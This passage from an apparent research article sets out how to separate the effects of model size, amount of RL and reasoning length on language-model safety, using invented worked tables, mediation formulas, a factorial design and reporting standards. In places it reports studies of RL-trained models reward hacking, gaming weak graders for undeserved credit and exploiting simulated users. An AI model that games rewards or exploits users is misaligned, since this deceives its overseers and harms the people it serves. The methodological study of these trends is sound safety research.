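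*SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting when reward hacking will begin, provides similar evidence. Its researchers varied the model size, number of attempts, learning rate and prompt order in an RL recipe, one at a time. These changes shifted when hacking began, and the method captured the shifts. If two models start hacking at different steps, comparing them at any single step partly measures how far each has progressed.

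### Matching by steps, reward or compute

A researcher comparing two model sizes has to decide what counts as an equal amount of RL. In an invented example, Model F has 2 billion parameters and Model G has 14 billion. After 1,000 steps, Model F solves 60% of its training problems and gives unsafe answers in 15% of cases. Model G reaches the same 60% after 300 steps. It gives unsafe answers in 5% of cases after 143 steps, 8% after 300 and 22% after 1,000.

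If both models write attempts of the same length, a step takes seven times as much compute for Model G as for Model F, because compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. Model G therefore uses as much compute in 1,000 / 7 ≈ 143 steps as Model F uses in 1,000.

| What the researcher matches | Model F | Model G | Apparent effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 15% (1,000 steps) | 5% (143 steps) | 10 points safer |
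| Reward reached | 15% (1,000 steps) | 8% (300 steps) | 7 points safer |
| Steps | 15% (1,000 steps) | 22% (1,000 steps) | 7 points less safe |

All three comparisons are correct, but they serve different purposes. Matching by compute helps a developer with a fixed budget choose which size to train. Matching by reward compares two models that do the task equally well. Matching by steps shows what happens when a team copies a recipe to a larger model without changing it, which here means seven times the compute and a higher final reward. If Model G's unsafe rate rises in a straight line between steps 300 and 1,000, it passes Model F's 15% at step 650, so any rule that stops Model G before then makes the larger model look safer.

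The models' unsafe rates before RL matter as well. Suppose that Model F was unsafe in 12% of cases before RL and Model G in 4%. RL then added 3 points to Model F's rate. It added 1 point to Model G's when the models were matched by compute, 4 when matched by reward and 18 when matched by steps. With matched rewards, Model G is still safer after RL (8% unsafe versus 15%), although RL raised its rate slightly more. A researcher who reports only the final rates would attribute to size an advantage that Model G had before RL began.

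The adversarial training experiments in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* show this with real models. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. They therefore benefit more than smaller models from the same number of rounds, but less from the same amount of compute. Comparisons of the attacker's effort also depend on whether researchers count iterations or compute. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes withstood a similar number of attack iterations, but each iteration against a larger model required more compute.

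In the study of 11 chat models, every model received 300 updates, so the 14B model used roughly 28 times as much compute as the 0.5B model if their answers were equally long. Matching by compute instead would mean stopping the larger models early or training the smaller ones for longer. Because each model's result is the largest gap recorded during its run, stopping early cannot raise it and training for longer cannot lower it. Matching by compute would therefore strengthen the finding that larger models are safer in Therapy Talk. It would weaken the opposite finding in Action Advice and Political QA, and might reverse it.

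Matching models by reward would probably also weaken those two findings, since larger models reached higher rewards there. Some of their extra exploitation may come from having learned more of what the simulated users wanted. In Therapy Talk, the three largest Qwen models ended with similar rewards, but the 4B model exploited users far more than the 7B and 14B models, so reward can't explain that difference.

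*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained the three models with the same settings. They ended with similar scores from the weak grader, and undeserved credit rose by a similar amount in each, so matching the models by training settings or by weak-grader score leads to the same conclusion. Matching by compute would change the comparison, because the 32B model uses about 4.6 times as much compute per token as the 7B model. If the 32B run were stopped once it had used as much compute as the 7B run, its undeserved credit would have risen less, and it would look better.

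Researchers sometimes can't match models by reward. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.3% on the mathematics tests in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, more than the 36.1% that Qwen2.5-1.5B reached at the end of its training, so no amount of RL on the 7B model corresponds to the smaller model's final score. Researchers could instead use the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to compare models that have made the same share of their possible gain. This requires estimating each model's ceiling, which takes a run long enough to approach it.

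Matching by compute also depends on response length. If Model G's attempts were twice as long as Model F's, Model G would use the same compute in about 71 steps instead of 143. If researchers published the unsafe rate, the reward and the number of tokens at every checkpoint, readers could apply all three rules.

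## Reasoning length as a result of reinforcement learning

RL changes the length of a model's attempts, which makes it hard to match models by compute. The change in length also matters for safety, because RL affects a model's answers through the length of its reasoning as well as through its weights.

### Why responses grew in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The reward for R1-Zero had no term for length, yet the model's responses kept growing during RL. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the model adapting on its own. If a hard problem takes several thousand tokens to solve, an attempt that stops early gets no reward, so rewarding correct answers can favor long reasoning. Some of the growth came when DeepSeek-AI raised the token limit.

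At one point in its training, R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025) found the same habit in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model R1-Zero was built from. Its answers to 500 mathematics questions already contained phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but more reflection didn't necessarily make it more accurate. RL therefore seems to have strengthened a habit from pretraining.

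### Length bias in the training objective

Liu and colleagues also found that a detail of the training formula can lengthen responses. DeepSeek-AI's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each answer the score $A_i$ described earlier, which is positive if the answer did better than the average of its group. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyzed, training encourages or discourages each token with a strength of roughly

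$$\frac{A_i}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have a score of −1, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000. Training discourages each token of the short answer with a strength of 0.002 and each token of the long one with a strength of 0.0002. Long wrong answers therefore survive training better than short ones. Among right answers, the division favors short ones.

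To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by response length or by the spread of the rewards. In both runs, responses got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. The corrected version limited this growth and made wrong answers to test questions much shorter. So learning to solve problems lengthens responses, and GRPO's formula adds to the increase.

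Liu and colleagues did not retrain R1-Zero, so it is unclear how much of the growth in its response length came from the formula. The bias may be common, though, since they found the same division by length in five open-source programs for PPO, an older RL algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it.

Two other papers link the extra length to wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *R²PO* (2026) measured the effect after 100 steps of GRPO on 100 grade-school problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at about 212. The 5% increase is small, but it was measured early in training.

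Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, an account of RL on a trillion-parameter model, reach the opposite conclusion about dividing each response's loss by its length. They left the division out at first because pretrained models answer briefly and they wanted longer reasoning. Without it, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens contributes about four times as much to the update as one of 500. Once responses had become too long, they restored the division to limit their length.

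The two accounts are compatible in principle. Without the division, training encourages long right answers and discourages long wrong answers more strongly in total, so the net effect depends on how often long answers are right. The evidence from Tang and colleagues is also less direct, because when they restored the division, they also removed a penalty for moving away from the starting model and restarted from a model fine-tuned on shortened reasoning.

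In tests on a 104-billion-parameter model, raising the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses much longer but barely increased the reward. One of the two format rewards tested made responses grow out of control without improving the reward.

### When RL shortens reasoning

Reasoning doesn't always get longer with more RL. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median responses of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B got shorter during RL, perhaps because shorter responses were more likely to finish within the token limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO shrank responses almost to nothing because the model learned to answer without reasoning. With the paper's own reward, responses grew without limit unless the reward included a length penalty. Developers can also shorten reasoning deliberately.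 *Leash* (2025) used RL with an adaptive length penalty to cut average responses to competition problems from 16,900 tokens to 6,200.

A derivation by Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, helps to explain why length can move in either direction. They consider a single question under idealized RL that rewards only a correct final answer, and split the model's possible responses into two groups. Let $I$ be the share of responses in one group, $C$ the accuracy of that group and $D$ the accuracy of the rest. The share then changes at the rate

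$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Hu and colleagues apply this to responses with and without tool use, but the derivation works for any split, including long and short responses. Suppose 20% of responses are long. If 60% of the long responses and 40% of the short ones are correct, the share of long responses grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.032. If a token limit cuts off so many long responses that only 20% of long responses are correct, their share shrinks at the same rate.

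On a question that the model always answers correctly, $C$ and $D$ are both 1, so the equation predicts no change. But *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses to such questions also got longer, both after supervised fine-tuning and after RL from the same base model. During RL, words that signal hesitation or checking, such as "however", became more common on both easy and hard questions. The paper suggests that training on hard questions makes the model more likely to write these words on every question, since the same weights handle them all. If so, RL on mathematics could also lengthen a model's reasoning about harmful requests, even though the reward doesn't cover them.

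### Reasoning in agents

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied RL to an 8-billion-parameter agent from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, rewarding it for code that passed its tests. Across 300 attempts at repairing real software, the agent's reasoning, which is only part of what it writes, rose from an average of 30.3 tokens per attempt to 65.4. This was because the agent reasoned more often. The number of separate blocks of reasoning rose from 0.21 to 0.44 per attempt, while the average block stayed at about 145 to 150 tokens.

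After RL, reasoning made up only about 1% of the 6,499 tokens that the agent wrote per attempt. The agent made 31% more tool calls than before RL. In a safety test of this agent, the extra calls would probably matter more than the 35 extra tokens of reasoning, because each call is another chance to do something harmful.

The effect on length depended on the training tasks. When Raoof and colleagues used the same starting model and recipe on freelance-style tasks checked by a language model, reasoning length fell by 42%. They seem to have tested the two agents on different tasks, since the same starting model wrote 0.63 self-correcting phrases per attempt in one comparison and 19.7 in the other. Part of the difference between the agents may therefore come from the tests. Late in the run on coding tasks, the agent reasoned much more and made fewer tool calls. About 80% of attempts ran out of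 time, and the reward fell from 0.51 to 0.14. The researchers used a copy of the agent saved before this happened.

### The influence of earlier supervised training

Supervised training before RL also affects reasoning length after RL, though RL can remove part of the difference. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter image-reading model on 2,000 examples, most of which contained at least four tool calls. They fine-tuned another copy on only 320 of these examples, chosen mainly for long reasoning before each call, and repeated them to keep the amount of training text similar. Both copies then went through the same RL. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens before each tool call.

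| Tool call | All examples, before RL | All examples, after RL | Selected examples, before RL | Selected examples, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 266 | 385 | 312 | 377 |
| Second | 147 | 162 | 185 | 202 |
| Third | 156 | 179 | 195 | 198 |

Before RL, the copy trained on the selected examples reasoned for about 40 to 45 more tokens before each call. After RL, the gap disappeared at the first call, remained at the second and halved at the third.

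These averages cover only responses that used a tool, and RL reduced such responses from about 60% of the total to between 5% and 8%. The model may have learned to reason for longer before its first call. Alternatively, it may have stopped using tools in most responses with little reasoning, which would raise the average among the responses that still used them.

### Direct and indirect effects

To separate the two ways RL can change safety, a researcher needs to know how copies of a model saved after different amounts of RL behave at each reasoning length. Model H is an invented example with one copy saved after little RL and another after much RL. The table shows how often each copy answers harmful requests unsafely.

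| | 1,000 reasoning tokens | 4,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Little RL | 10% | 6% |
| Much RL | 18% | 12% |

Suppose that RL also lengthens the model's natural reasoning from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Let $U(r, \ell)$ be the unsafe rate of copy $r$ at length $\ell$, where $r$ is 0 for little RL and 1 for much RL, and let $\ell_r$ be the natural length of copy $r$. The total effect compares the two copies when each reasons for as long as it normally would:

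$$\text{TE} = U(1, \ell_1) - U(0, \ell_0) = 12 - 10 = +2 \text{ points}$$

The controlled direct effect compares them at the same length:

$$\text{CDE}(\ell) = U(1, \ell) - U(0, \ell)$$

It is +8 points at 1,000 tokens and +6 at 4,000. The indirect effect keeps the copy the same and changes only the length, from the one that the lightly trained copy would choose to the one that the heavily trained copy would choose:

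$$\text{IE}(r) = U(r, \ell_1) - U(r, \ell_0)$$

This is −4 points for the copy with little RL and −6 for the copy with much RL. The total effect is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect, but only in certain pairs:

$$\text{TE} = \text{CDE}(\ell_0) + \text{IE}(1) = 8 - 6 \qquad \text{TE} = \text{CDE}(\ell_1) + \text{IE}(0) = 6 - 4$$

Adding +8 and −4 would give +4, which is wrong, because longer reasoning helps the heavily trained copy more than the lightly trained one.

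A developer who releases the heavily trained copy with its default settings needs to know the total effect, and might accept a 2-point increase in the unsafe rate. But a customer who limits reasoning to 1,000 tokens to save money would get an unsafe rate of 18% instead of 10%. The same could happen if the developer later shortened the reasoning with a length penalty like the one in *Leash*.

A small total effect is also easy to miss. With 500 requests, the standard error of the difference between 10% and 12% is about 2 points, so a researcher would probably report that RL did not affect safety. The same test would almost certainly detect the 8-point effect at 1,000 tokens.

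In this example, longer reasoning hides most of the harm from RL. It could also add to the harm. Wu and colleagues found that visible reasoning contains more unsafe text as it gets longer, so if the reasoning text were scored, the indirect effect would probably increase the unsafe rate.

Real models reason for a different length on each request, so $\ell_r$ stands for a set of lengths, one per request. Researchers can record how long each copy reasons about every request and then try to make one copy use the other's lengths. Anyone with the saved copies can run both on the same request, whereas medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

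### Adjusting for the observed length

Two cells in Model H's table are hard to fill, because the lightly trained copy doesn't normally reason for 4,000 tokens and the heavily trained copy doesn't normally stop at 1,000. Letting both copies respond freely and then comparing only responses of similar length, or including length in a regression, can give misleading results when a question's difficulty affects both length and safety.

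Suppose that neither RL nor reasoning length affects safety. Both copies of a model answer 2% of plainly harmful requests and 20% of borderline ones unsafely, whatever the length of the response. RL only makes long responses more common. Each copy responds to 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Responses | Copy | Plainly harmful | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Little RL | 100 | 500 | 102 of 600 (17.0%) |
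| Long | Much RL | 600 | 900 | 192 of 1,500 (12.8%) |
| Short | Little RL | 900 | 500 | 118 of 1,400 (8.4%) |
| Short | Much RL | 400 | 100 | 28 of 500 (5.6%) |
| All | Little RL | 1,000 | 1,000 | 220 of 2,000 (11.0%) |
| All | Much RL | 1,000 | 1,000 | 220 of 2,000 (11.0%) |

The totals correctly show that RL made no difference. But among responses of similar length, RL appears to make the model 3 to 4 points safer. Long responses also look about twice as dangerous as short ones. A researcher who adjusted for length would conclude that RL has a good direct effect and a bad indirect effect that cancel out, although neither exists.

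The error arises because the lightly trained copy reasons at length mainly about borderline requests, which prompt 83% of its long responses. The heavily trained copy reasons at length about most requests, so borderline ones prompt only 60% of its long responses. Comparing the two copies' long responses therefore means comparing responses to different mixtures of requests.

Looking at each kind of request separately would solve the problem in this example, but researchers rarely know how difficult a request is for a particular model. *LSPO* (2025) describes response length as a proxy for the model's estimate of difficulty. Length would then be a measure of difficulty as well as a possible cause of unsafe answers.

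RL can also create a link between length and errors. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong across six mathematics datasets, even among responses that finished well before the token limit. Wrong responses were only slightly longer than right ones in the base models, but the difference was clearer after RL or distillation from R1. The length bias in GRPO would produce this pattern by lengthening wrong answers. Some of the effect of RL would then appear as an effect of length in a regression.

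Comparing several responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty but not of bad starts. An ordinary regression that leaves out bad starts wrongly attributes the resulting errors to reasoning length. But RL may change how often a model starts badly, and if it does, adjusting for bad starts removes part of the effect of RL.

Selecting responses by tool use causes a similar problem. Hu and colleagues report accuracy among responses that used a tool, but they caution that models may use tools on different questions, so this accuracy does not show how much the tools helped.

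### Forcing a length

Making both copies reason for the same length avoids this confounding, because the experimenter sets the length regardless of the question's difficulty. However, it can put a model in a situation it never encountered in training. For most of its run, R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. If an experimenter cuts off a late copy at 1,000 tokens, it has to answer from unfinished reasoning, a skill that its RL gave it little incentive to learn.

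Early checkpoints have the opposite problem. Tang and colleagues began RL with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps, so a checkpoint saved at step 700 has never received a reward for a longer response. If an experimenter makes it reason for 16,000 tokens, about three quarters of the text is beyond the length its RL covered.

Budget forcing can distort the estimate of the direct effect. Suppose Model H's 18% unsafe rate at 1,000 tokens was measured with budget forcing, and 5 of those percentage points arose only because the cutoff interrupted its reasoning. A copy that had learned to reason briefly would then be unsafe 13% of the time, so the direct effect at that length would be +3 points instead of +8. The 18% figure would still be the right one for a product that cuts reasoning off in the same way.

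Developers can avoid the interruption by training a model to reason at several lengths, as Aggarwal and Welleck did with L1. Tang and colleagues used separate system prompts for low, medium and high effort in their last stage of RL. At low effort, the finished model averaged 2,353 tokens and solved 68.8% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition. It averaged 8,085 tokens and solved 90.8% at medium effort, and averaged 20,817 tokens and solved 91.4% at high effort.

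Tang and colleagues sorted the training questions by difficulty, so the model was trained at low effort only on easy questions, not hard ones. Its score at high effort was also 1.8 points below its best score before this stage, which they attribute partly to interference from the shorter settings. As with L1, safety results from the three settings would apply only to the retrained model.

Researchers can check whether imposing a reasoning length changes a model's behavior by imposing the length the model would have chosen anyway. If Model H's heavily trained copy is unsafe 12% of the time when it freely reasons for 4,000 tokens, but 15% of the time when an experimenter imposes that length, the extra 3 percentage points come from imposing the length.

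## Experiments that vary size, training and reasoning length separately

A team that can set a model's reasoning length and has checkpoints saved during RL can measure the effects of reasoning length and RL at one model size. If it repeats this at several sizes, it can vary all three factors, but it has to choose which combinations to test.

### Why changing one factor at a time isn't enough

The simplest plan is to choose a baseline and change one factor at a time. A crossed, or factorial, design instead tests every combination. The table shows invented results for both plans, with two levels of each factor. Each percentage is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely.

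| Size | RL | 1,000 reasoning tokens | 8,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Little | 20% | 18% |
| Small | Much | 24% | 22% |
| Large | Little | 14% | 12% |
| Large | Much | 18% | 30% |

A team that starts from the top left cell and changes one factor at a time sees only four of the eight results. It learns that a larger size lowers the unsafe rate by 6 points, more RL raises it by 4, and longer reasoning lowers it by 2. If these effects added up, a large, heavily trained model that reasons at length would be unsafe in 20 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 16% of cases. The actual rate is 30%, which the team misses because it never tests that combination, the one a developer is most likely to release.

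Adding up the effects gives the right answer for the other three untested cells, so checking one of those would not have revealed the problem. The error comes from an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. At a given size, the interaction between RL and reasoning length is a difference between two differences:

$$I = \big[U(\text{much, long}) - U(\text{little, long})\big] - \big[U(\text{much, short}) - U(\text{little, short})\big]$$

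$U$ is the unsafe rate. The interaction $I$ is (22 − 18) − (24 − 20) = 0 points for the small model and (30 − 12) − (18 − 14) = 14 points for the large model. A team that tested every combination of RL and reasoning length, but only in the small model, would therefore also have missed the interaction.

Statisticians have long warned that changing one factor at a time can miss interactions. The course notes *Multi-Factor Experiments* give the example of manure that suits some types of corn better than others, which a farmer who varies one thing at a time would never discover. Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, argued against the view that industrial engineers could ignore interactions. Changing one factor at a time works well if the effects add up, but some safety results suggest that they don't. For example, McDonald and colleagues found that longer reasoning improved InternVL's accuracy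 on altered images much more after adversarial training than before it.

A crossed design also gives more evidence about each factor, because the team can compare short with long reasoning four times instead of once. But averaging those comparisons can mislead. In the table, longer reasoning changes the unsafe rate by −2, −2, −2 and +12 points, and the average of +1.5 doesn't match the change in any of the four models.

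### A crossed experiment with chess models

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* crossed model size with pretraining and RL in language models that play chess. It measured how well the models solved puzzles and did not test safety, but the same design would work for safety experiments.

The researchers chose chess because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. Their models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens for writing chess moves, not ordinary language. Each model first learned to predict moves in human games. The researchers then fine-tuned it on puzzles with written reasoning, in the form of possible continuations of the game. During reinforcement learning, a model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

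One study ran RL on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting each size from several amounts of pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations of size and pretraining. It tested each model repeatedly during its 1,000 to 5,000 RL updates, so a single run gave results for many amounts of RL.

One formula summarizes the results:

$$R = f(\text{pretraining loss}) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - 20\big)$$

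$R$ is the share of puzzles a model solves in one attempt, $N$ is its parameter count, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is the RL compute in arithmetic operations. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. The function $g$ gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If $g$ were the same for every model, the effect of RL would not depend on model size or pretraining.

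$g$ rose with the amount of pretraining (a correlation of 0.84) and more weakly with size. When the researchers refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the gain from each tenfold increase in RL by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. So if larger models in a safety study respond differently to RL, the cause could be their pretraining rather than their size.

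Several of the study's difficulties would also affect a safety experiment:

- **Ceilings.** On the easiest puzzles, the larger models soon solved nearly everything, so RL appeared to help them less. A model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests has the same problem, because neither RL nor longer reasoning can improve its score much.
- **Errors that affect sizes differently.** The researchers had intended to adjust how the models track token positions in long texts, but the change was missing from their supervised fine-tuning. Correcting it helped the smaller models most, so part of the measured effect of size may come from this mistake.
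- **Extrapolation.** When the researchers predicted the results of one size from the other three, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest. Predictions for models larger than any in the experiment may be worse still.
- **Reasoning length.** The researchers recorded how long the models reasoned but did not set it, so the study can't separate the direct effect of RL from its effect through length.

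They also found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. To vary the amount of pretraining, they used 14 copies of the model saved during a single run, at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

### Separating the two effects in published charts

Outside researchers rarely have copies of a model saved during RL, but they can compare published scores. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reported that the model improved both with more RL and with more time spent thinking. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord (2025) tried to work out how much each contributes.

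Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had used to build the newer model. He plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens written. The reasoning model's scores at different lengths fell roughly on a straight line, and the older model's score lay slightly below it. He attributed the vertical gap at the older model's length to RL, and the rise along the line beyond that length to longer reasoning.

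| Test | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had earlier estimated a roughly even split between the effects of training and reasoning length. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched off to measure the effect of training alone. But even then the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the estimate attributed some of the effect of length to training. Ord's comparison avoids this problem by using equal lengths.

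However, Ord's percentages depend on the reasoning length at which he compares the models. His split corresponds to one of the two ways of adding direct and indirect effects for Model H. The other way would let the older model reason about 30 times as long, as the new model could on MATH, and compare the two at that length. If the older model gained nothing from the extra length, this method would credit RL with all 34 points on MATH, instead of 6. His charts have only one point for the older model, so they don't show how much it would gain. Ord writes that RL taught the new model to use longer reasoning productively, which suggests that much of the gain is an interaction that needs both RL and longer reasoning.

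In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the gains from more RL with those from longer reasoning. In OpenAI's charts, 100 times as much RL raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much reasoning raised it from about 20% to 80%. He concluded that ten times as much RL improves performance about as much as three times as much reasoning. If the model also reasoned for longer as RL went on, the RL gain includes some of the effect of reasoning length.

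Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that these slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that a better algorithm can make RL much more efficient. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, for example, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute. Ord's paper does include a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which partly answers the complaint about the axis.

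Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that newer models may write more because they take on bigger tasks, not because they spend more effort on the same task. It suggests measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the work. The distinction also matters in safety tests of agents, because an agent with a bigger task writes more and has more chances to break a rule. Comparisons of reasoning length therefore need to use the same tasks.

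All of these figures measure ability. Plotting unsafe answers against reasoning length for a reasoning model and its predecessor would give a safety version of Ord's chart, but it would still mix the effect of RL with the effects of every other change between the two releases.

### A 64-cell design for safety

Suppose a team trains models with 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters. It gives each model 1,000 RL updates and saves copies before RL and after 100, 300 and 1,000 updates. It then tests every copy with reasoning budgets of 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. This makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of size, training and reasoning length. With 500 prompts and five responses to each, every combination has 2,500 responses and the experiment has 160,000.

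| Factor | What the team pays to add another level |
|---|---|
| Size | A new RL run, and also pretraining and safety training if no suitable model exists |
| RL | Storage for one more copy, and more responses |
| Reasoning length | More responses |

Only varying size requires new training, so the 64 cells need just four RL runs. If every response used its full budget, the team would generate 850 million tokens, which would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. With the default settings used by Khatri and colleagues, the four RL runs would take up to 3.7 × 10²¹ operations, about 200 times as many. Leaving out budgets or copies would therefore save very little compute, and the team might miss a cell that behaves differently.

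For the comparison to work, several things have to stay the same:

- **Starting models.** All four sizes need the same architecture and the same pretraining data. A released family of models is suitable only if its developer built every size in the same way, which isn't true of the whole Qwen3 family.
- **Safety training.** Every size should see the same safety examples before RL. Larger models may learn more from them, and the copies saved before RL will show this.
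- **RL.** The training problems, reward and settings should be the same. Since the same recipe can be a different dose for each size, the team also needs to record tokens and reward at every copy.
- **Testing.** The prompts, the method of setting length and the judge should be the same in all cells, and the judge should read the same part of the output.

The team should also let every copy choose its own reasoning length. This adds 16 cells and 40,000 responses, and shows whether the imposed budgets themselves change the models' behavior. A second prompt set of harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether a model has become safer or only refuses more.

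At an unsafe rate of 10%, the standard error in one cell is 0.6 percentage points if all 2,500 responses are independent, and 1.3 points if the five responses to each prompt always agree. An interaction combines four cells, so its standard error would be about twice as large, or 1.2 to 2.7 points. The experiment would easily detect the 14-point interaction in the invented table but could miss one of 2 or 3 points.

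Extra responses don't reduce the variation between training runs. With one run per size, the team has only four data points for judging the effect of size. Even if size made no difference, the four results would rise or fall steadily with size one time in 12. Repeating the 0.5B run four more times would add about 5% to the RL compute and would show how much results vary between runs with the same setup. Larger models might vary more or less than this one, but repeating the 32B run once would add 75%.

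### Equal capability or equal cost

The team can also use the 64 cells to compare models that need the same amount of compute to run or that perform equally well. At two operations per parameter for each token, an 8B model that writes 4,000 tokens uses as much compute as a 32B model that writes 1,000. The table gives invented results for these two sizes after 1,000 RL updates.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Operations per answer | Mathematics score | Unsafe answers |
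|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,000 | 16 trillion | 50% | 12% |
| 8B | 4,000 | 64 trillion | 60% | 9% |
| 32B | 250 | 16 trillion | 60% | 16% |
| 32B | 1,000 | 64 trillion | 70% | 10% |

With 1,000 reasoning tokens each, the larger model is 2 points safer. With equal compute, the smaller model is 4 points safer at 16 trillion operations and 1 point safer at 64 trillion. At equal capability, with both models scoring 60% in mathematics, the smaller model is 7 points safer but uses four times as much compute.

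Only the comparison at equal length estimates the effect of size, because the other two also change reasoning length. The comparison at equal cost helps an operator with a fixed budget per answer. The comparison at equal capability helps a customer who needs a certain quality of work and wants the safest model that provides it. It can also show whether two models differ in safety for reasons other than ability, which matters when an unsafe act takes skill.

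Training uses compute once, whereas reasoning uses it for every answer. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compared different ways to split a fixed amount of training compute between pretraining and RL. For its 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best puzzle scores rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A safety study could look for the split that gives the fewest unsafe answers, which may differ from the one that gives the best scores.

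Public data on equally capable models usually come from models released at different times. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. GPT-5.2, released eight months later, needed about 5 million for a similar score. A difference in safety between these two models at that score would be as hard to explain as one between o1 and o3.

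### What a study should report

To attribute a trend to size, RL or reasoning length, readers need:

- the parameter count, starting model and amount of pretraining for each model
- the number of RL updates and tokens behind each copy, the reward it had reached, and any change in the training tasks or reward along the way
- the requested and actual reasoning length in each cell, how the experimenters set it, and how many responses they cut off
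- the unsafe rate in every cell, alongside scores for ability and for answering harmless requests
- the number of training runs at each size, and how much repeated runs differed
- the test prompts and the judge's instructions, including whether the judge read the reasoning, the answer or both
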